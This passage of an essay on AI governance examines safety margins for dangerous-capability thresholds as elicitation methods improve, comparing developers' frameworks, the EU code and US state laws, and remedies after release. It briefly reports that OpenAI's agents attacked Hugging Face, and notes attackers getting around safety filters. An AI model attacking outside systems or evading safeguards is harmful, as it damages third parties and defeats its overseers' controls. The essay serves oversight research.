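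Like tests of the model, tests of these safeguards need a date, because attackers keep finding ways around filters. A filter that stopped every known attack in 2026 may not stop attacks invented later. Monitoring also doesn't cover anyone running a stolen copy of the model.

For a hosted model, the best choice is probably to combine a test result that expires after several months, a margin for the months between tests, and monitoring throughout. The margin can then be small enough that the estimate of g matters little. A developer that releases a model's weights can neither monitor the model nor withdraw it, so it has to rely mostly on direct evidence about what a determined attacker could do with the model, including through fine-tuning, and on protections outside the model, such as screening orders for dangerous materials.

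### Is any margin arbitrary?

Critics could fairly object that a margin based on guesses only looks scientific. Using Lifland and colleagues' figures, two careful analysts could choose three-year factors of about 60 and 63,000, and no existing data would show which was right.

Leaving no margin is also a guess. A developer that acts only at D assumes that g is 1 or that H is zero, and the large rises on fixed models make the first assumption hard to defend in general. An explicit margin at least lets others see the assumptions and correct them.

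The formula can also show the assumptions behind an existing rule. Davidson and colleagues describe a 2023 policy in which Anthropic counted a task as passed if the model succeeded 10% of the time, partly to leave a safety buffer. Suppose that a 50% success rate would be dangerous and that the tasks follow the HumanEval curve, which is a large assumption. Moving from 10% to 50% would then take about 77 times more effective compute. This margin would last almost four years if g is 3, but less than two if g is 10. Someone who thinks the rule is too strict or too lax can say which of these numbers they dispute.

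The objection is much stronger for long periods. For six months, the factors derived from Lifland and colleagues run from 2.0 to 6.3, a range that a developer can plan for. For three years, the range is so wide that the choice of factor would mostly reflect how cautious the analyst is. A developer should not use a three-year factor as its main argument for releasing weights.

### The cost of false alarms

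A wide margin also restricts models that would never have become dangerous. Customers lose useful features, researchers lose access, and staff may stop taking the threshold seriously if harmless models keep crossing it.

The burden of a margin can be estimated from how much earlier it makes safeguards apply. Pimpale and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute used in large training runs doubles about every nine months. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* estimates that better training algorithms add a factor of about 3.5 a year. Together, these estimates imply that the effective compute of new models grows almost ninefold a year. At that rate, a margin factor of 1.7 brings safeguards forward by only about three months, while a factor of 27 brings them forward by about a year and a half, which could cover several generations of models.

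Developers can reduce the burden of a margin by making the first response less restrictive. When a model reaches the margin, they could do more elicitation, monitor the model more closely and prepare stronger safeguards, keeping the most restrictive measures for models closer to D. If better tests then show that the model is further from danger than it seemed, developers can relax the response.

How many false alarms to accept depends on how much harm a missed dangerous model would cause. Suppose safeguards cost $10 million and would prevent all of the $1 billion of damage that a dangerous model would otherwise cause. They are worth their cost if the chance that the model becomes dangerous during the period exceeds 1%, so the policy could be sensible even if most alarms were false. A developer should therefore base the margin on a high but plausible value of g instead of its best guess, especially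 for open weights, where it can't correct a mistake later. For a less serious harm, such as spam written with the model's help, the same calculation could justify a narrow margin or none.

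## What do developers' frameworks and the law require?

Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each once promised or aimed to retest their models at fixed multiples of training compute, but all three have since dropped those figures. Their later frameworks still take into account that methods may improve after release, but none gives a margin that an outsider could check. Of the public rules, the European Union's code of practice deals most directly with an unchanged model that becomes more capable as methods improve. The laws of California and New York mostly leave that case to the developers.

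### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

When Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, it expected to act on many of the rules before it could specify the rest, which it called "building the airplane while flying it". It did specify that it would retest after every fourfold increase in effective compute and every three months, use 1% of compute for elicitation, and keep a sixfold buffer below the dangerous level. The change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) records what later happened to these numbers.

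A sixfold buffer is a margin factor of 6, in the terms of the previous section. For a released model with fixed weights, it would last about 20 months if new methods triple effective compute each year, and about nine months if they multiply it by ten. If a model is still in training, its effective compute can grow fourfold before the next test, which leaves a factor of only 1.5 for new methods. That is enough if methods multiply effective compute by up to five a year with tests every three months, or by up to about 2.3 a year with tests every six months.

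Anthropic never fully applied the buffer. In an October 2024 review of its first year under the policy, it reported that it had not designed its tests in one area to establish the sixfold distance, because its techniques could not give confident predictions. It had also finished one round of tests three days late, and some tests lacked basic methods such as step-by-step reasoning or choosing the best of several answers. Anthropic nevertheless believed the risk of substantial under-elicitation was low. Commenting on *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a critical LessWrong post, an Anthropic employee conceded that there had been significant under-elicitation, but thought the models were far enough below the thresholds that better elicitation was unlikely to take them across. Luck mattered as much as policy here, because a model closer to a threshold would have needed both the missing methods and the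 full buffer.

Version 2.0, which took effect that month, lengthened the interval from three months to six and dropped the 1% and sixfold figures. Anthropic explained that the short interval had made its teams prioritize frequent tests over good ones, and that nobody could yet say how wide the buffer should be. Testers now had to match the effort they expected from attackers and estimate informally how further training and research would change the results.

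The longer interval was a reasonable tradeoff. It gives outsiders three more months to invent methods, but it also gives testers time to apply existing ones, which produced most of GPT-4o's large gain on the high-school hacking test. Dropping the buffer is harder to defend, because outsiders can't check an informal estimate. The LessWrong post also objected that Anthropic had promised only to check "routinely" whether six months had passed, when it could have promised a full assessment at least every six months.

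The revised rule in version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) required a full assessment of a model if automated tests showed a gain equal to a fourfold increase in effective compute, or if six months of new fine-tuning and elicitation methods had accumulated. The rule covered existing models as well as new ones. Anthropic counted months because it had no way to measure how much the new methods added to a model's capabilities.

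In the assessment, testers had to show that the model was unlikely to reach a threshold "absent surprising advances in widely accessible post-training enhancements". If they couldn't, Anthropic would treat the model as having crossed it. Testers therefore had to account for ordinary progress in elicitation, but not for breakthroughs or for methods that only a few groups can use. Leaving out those methods suits a threshold for helping people with basic technical training to make weapons. It suits the same policy's threshold for helping state weapons programmes much less well, because a state can develop its own methods.

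Anthropic acted on this rule in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with its stricter ASL-3 safeguards. It had not established that the model needed them, but it could no longer rule that out. Version 2.2 also required temporary protections for a released model found to be over a threshold. If those were not enough, Anthropic would withdraw the model and offer a less capable one until the full safeguards were ready.

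### What version 3 changed

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and had amended it four times by July. The July version, 3.4, has neither the fourfold compute trigger nor the six months of accumulated methods. Instead, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months covering all its publicly available models. It must also produce a separate analysis between reports if it releases a significantly more capable model, or finds that a model it uses internally poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research.

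A new harness for an old model triggers neither of these. The next Risk Report should take it into account, but each report may describe the situation as it stood up to 30 days before publication. A method that appears just after one cut-off date could therefore go about seven months before a report covers it. Anthropic may include later information, but the policy doesn't require it to.

The consequences of crossing a threshold are also less definite. Earlier versions of the policy committed Anthropic to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. Version 3 separates what Anthropic plans to do from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic declines to commit to following the recommendations unilaterally. It argues that if careful developers paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace of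 AI development. Anthropic still promises to delay development or release in some cases, for example if it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. But the policy no longer has a general rule for withdrawing a released model that is later found to be over a threshold.

Researchers at GovAI, an AI governance research centre, think it is better to be honest about such constraints than to keep commitments that a company won't follow. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, they welcome the new reports but note that these still rely largely on Anthropic's account of itself. They also worry that other companies will use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

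One threshold in version 3.4, for AI that dramatically speeds up AI research, does allow for forecasts. Anthropic can count it as met if it either observes or expects a doubling in the rate of progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Anthropic declared in a stock-market filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. A day earlier, Anthropic had reported that its newest released model did not seem to meet the threshold by itself.

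Counting expected progress lets a developer act without waiting for slow evidence. METR had reviewed the same risk the week before, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), and thought it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the threshold. Zinner reports that METR estimated the acceleration at a factor of 1.97, against a threshold of 2, and that most of the researchers involved still leaned towards thinking Anthropic had not crossed it. Outsiders can't check Anthropic's later determination in the same way, because its forecasts are not public. The policy's thresholds for chemical and biological weapons have no clause about expected progress, although a new elicitation method could matter just as much there.

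### Google DeepMind's alert threshold

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework had similar numbers at first. In the May 2024 version, the company aimed to test its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. The second version, from February 2025, dropped both figures but kept the idea of a safety buffer.

The buffer is an "alert threshold" set below the level that requires safeguards. A model that reaches the alert threshold might reach the higher level before the next round of tests. The alert threshold therefore has the same purpose as the margin derived in the previous section, though Google DeepMind does not publish a formula or a width. The company can test more often or move the alert threshold if progress outpaces the buffer. Its testers also give models harnesses and other aids, so that the systems they test are closer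 to the ones people will build.

The company used this mechanism in 2025, when Gemini 2.5 Pro passed an alert threshold for hacking without reaching the critical level. It thought a revised model might reach that level within months, and sped up its work on safeguards. But it was preparing for new versions of Gemini, so the episode doesn't show whether the buffer is wide enough for new methods applied to the same weights.

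### OpenAI's framework and GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, called for new tests whenever effective compute more than doubled or a major algorithmic breakthrough occurred. The second version, announced in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), no longer includes the rule about effective compute.

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* is unusually clear that one round of testing gives only a lower bound on what people may get from a model, because harnesses and other methods keep improving. Under the framework, testers should use the best available harnesses and a version of the model that hardly ever refuses, and should fine-tune the model if OpenAI plans to release the weights. OpenAI also commits to following advances in elicitation and repeating its tests as needed, but the framework sets no interval or margin for retesting,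 so the timing is entirely up to the company.

OpenAI's framework has two capability levels. A model at the High level needs safeguards before release, while one at the Critical level needs them during development, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. A model reaches the Critical level in hacking if, for example, it can use tools to find and exploit serious unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. The definition therefore covers the model together with its tools.

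The LessWrong post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* pointed out in 2025 that the new version did not specify the safeguards a Critical model would require. The framework required OpenAI to halt further development of such a model until it had specified them.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical hacking capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. It had reached this conclusion the night before, after several days of internal tests and expert assessments. On 18 August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company described the evidence as preliminary and connected it with a recent incident in which its agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face.

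OpenAI tightened the isolation of its research systems and restricted their network access. It also paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run and began preparing another version of the framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026). On 1 September it placed GPT-6 Astra at the Critical level, as it describes in *Path to Astra*. Two days later it began releasing the model to selected customers, but limited the full hacking capabilities to a small group of testers.

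Under the "cannot rule out" standard, OpenAI strengthened its controls more than three weeks before it settled the classification. A rule that required proof would have left the old controls in place during that time. Because the highest level was unspecified, OpenAI had to design the safeguards while it was already developing the model that needed them.

Astra doesn't show what OpenAI would do if a new method took a model over a threshold after release, because OpenAI classified Astra while the model was still under its control. Later hacking methods can't raise that classification, since Critical is the highest level. But they can make the safeguards less effective, because a new way around the filters would give customers the abilities that OpenAI had withheld.

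The table compares the three frameworks in the versions described above.

| Framework | Margin for later methods | What prompts a new assessment | If a released model is over a threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | No figure | A report every three to six months, or a significantly more capable model | Anthropic reassesses the risk and its safeguards, with no general rule on withdrawal |
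| Google DeepMind, second version | An alert threshold of unpublished width | Regular tests, more often if progress is fast | Google DeepMind draws up a response plan |
| OpenAI, second version | No figure, but each test counts as a lower bound | New frontier models, major changes in how OpenAI offers a model, better elicitation methods "as needed" | OpenAI reviews whether its safeguards are sufficient |

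Companies can also carry an outdated result forward from one model to the next. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, describes a common shortcut in which a developer treats a new model as safe if it performs worse than an older one already judged safe. This shortcut has the same weakness as OpenAI's comparison of gpt-oss with o3, so the developer should first retest the older model with current methods.

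### How an outside assessment scored the frameworks

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI scored the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%.

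In the section on analysing and evaluating risk, which matters most for safety margins, the median score was 17%, and the best existing practices combined scored only 39%. Stelling and colleagues want a company to state how much risk it accepts, translate this into measurable thresholds, leave a safety margin below them, and specify the safeguards that each threshold requires. They also point out that a better harness can require new safeguards even if the model's capabilities stay the same.

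Most frameworks scored poorly because of vague wording. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, often because it used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. Many companies wrote that they "may consider" important steps or would take them "as appropriate". Some had weakened earlier commitments without a clear justification. An outsider can't tell from such wording whether a company would act on a new elicitation method, or whether doing nothing would break its commitments.

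These scores measure written commitments, so a company with a low score may still test carefully. A precise rule doesn't guarantee good practice either, as Anthropic's experience with the sixfold buffer shows. SaferAI used its own earlier proposal as the standard, and other experts might weight the criteria differently. Anthropic's leading score is out of date because the company rewrote its policy two months after the assessment appeared.

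### The European Union's code of practice

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the binding AI Act. Its chapter on safety and security applies to the most advanced models. Three parts of that chapter address elicitation methods that improve after a model's release.

The first concerns elicitation. Signatories must test their models with state-of-the-art methods, which can include harnesses, tools, fine-tuning and larger budgets. The testing must at least match both what people who want to misuse the model could realistically do and how signatories expect others to use it. A developer that tested a coding model only with a weak harness would not meet this requirement, even if it reported the result accurately.

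Signatories must also include a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. The margin must allow for capability improvements after the assessment and for the possibility that the tests under-elicited the model. The code requires the margin to be "appropriate" but gives no number, so a regulator needs to see the assumptions behind each company's choice.

Finally, the code requires a developer to give the EU's AI Office a report explaining why the model's risks are acceptable and listing foreseeable conditions under which that explanation would no longer hold. The developer must update the report if it has reason to believe that something has seriously undermined the explanation. The code's examples of what could do so include new tools, more computing power for each answer, and advances in testing methods. A new harness that takes an unchanged model over a threshold would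 clearly count too.

Developers must also update the report on their most capable models at least every six months, unless the model's "capabilities, propensities, and/or affordances" are unchanged. The scope of this exception depends on what "capability" means. On Harding and Sharadin's account, a fixed model's capabilities never change, so a developer could argue that no regular update is due. The code's examples weaken that argument, because they include access to new tools as a possible change in the model's capabilities or affordances (roughly, what it has the means to do). The AI Office could settle the question by stating that new elicitation methods count as such a change.

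Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can ask a company for documents, test its models, fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and order it to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The code is still voluntary, and a company that hasn't signed it can show compliance in other ways. But if a signatory doesn't update a report when it should, the old report is now a legal problem as well as a scientific one.

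### California and New York

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and review it at least once a year. They must also publish a report when they release a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one.

A developer probably doesn't need to write a new report when a fixed model gets a new harness. The model's weights are the same, and if a customer built the harness, the developer hasn't released anything. The law lets each developer explain in its framework how it decides whether a modification is substantial, so a developer could choose to count major new tools that it adds itself. A developer must also report critical safety incidents, but by the time it does, the new method may already have contributed to harm.

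The law can still cover later methods through a company's own framework. If a company promises to retest its released models every six months and doesn't, it has broken its framework, and California can fine it up to $1 million per violation. Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation is legally unclear. Holding companies to their own frameworks also gives them a reason to be vague, because a promise to retest "as needed" is much harder to break than one to retest every six months.

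New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to a legal summary on Mondaq, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). New York's legislators amended it to follow California's law closely, so it probably leaves the same gap. Its deadline for reporting safety incidents is 72 hours, compared with California's usual 15 days, but both deadlines apply only after an incident has occurred.

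OpenAI (2026) has published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to show how its practices meet the EU code and California's law. The Preparedness Framework remains the basis for its safety decisions and includes practices that go beyond the legal requirements. Readers therefore need both documents to distinguish what OpenAI must do about a new elicitation method from what it intends to do.

A small amendment could close the gap in the state laws by requiring developers to update a model's published assessment when they learn of a method that seriously undermines it, even if they have not changed the model. The EU code already has wording for such a duty. To keep the work manageable, legislators could limit the duty to models still in service and to methods that bring a model close to a capability threshold.

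### What can a developer do after release?

If a new harness raises a two-year-old model's hacking ability above a threshold, the developer's options depend mainly on who holds the weights.

| Remedy | Hosted model | Open weights |
|---|---|---|
| Strengthen filters and monitoring | Takes effect for every customer | Affects only the copies that the developer hosts |
| Limit the model to approved users | Possible within days | Impossible for existing copies |
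| Withdraw or replace the model | Ends access, unless somebody has stolen the weights | Stops downloads from the developer, but not use or sharing of existing copies |
| Warn those at risk | Useful while the developer prepares a fix | Often the most useful remedy left |

A hosting company should start with the mildest remedy that works. Withdrawing a model disrupts hospitals, software firms and others who built products around it, and the new harness may be dangerous in only one field. The company could filter out dangerous requests in that field while it retests the model, then restrict access further if the filters fail. It needs to prepare these steps before anyone publishes the method, because it won't have time to negotiate new customer contracts afterward.

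A regulator could make the developer and the main download sites remove open weights, but this would stop only some casual users. The developer can still help others prepare, for example by using the model to find flaws in common software and reporting them before attackers exploit them.

The Frontier Model Forum notes that when a developer should test depends partly on how easily it can reverse a release. For open weights, this means doing more of the testing before publication. One option is to host the model for six months, then publish the weights only if nobody has found a dangerous use. Customers would try many more harnesses than the developer's staff, and the developer could offer prizes for strong results, as Petrov and Volkov propose.

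The delay would frustrate researchers who need the weights, and some developers would lose users to competitors that publish immediately. The trial also would not show the effects of fine-tuning unless the developer let trusted testers fine-tune the model. But six months of use would reveal the elicitation methods that customers can find quickly, while the developer can still keep the weights private.
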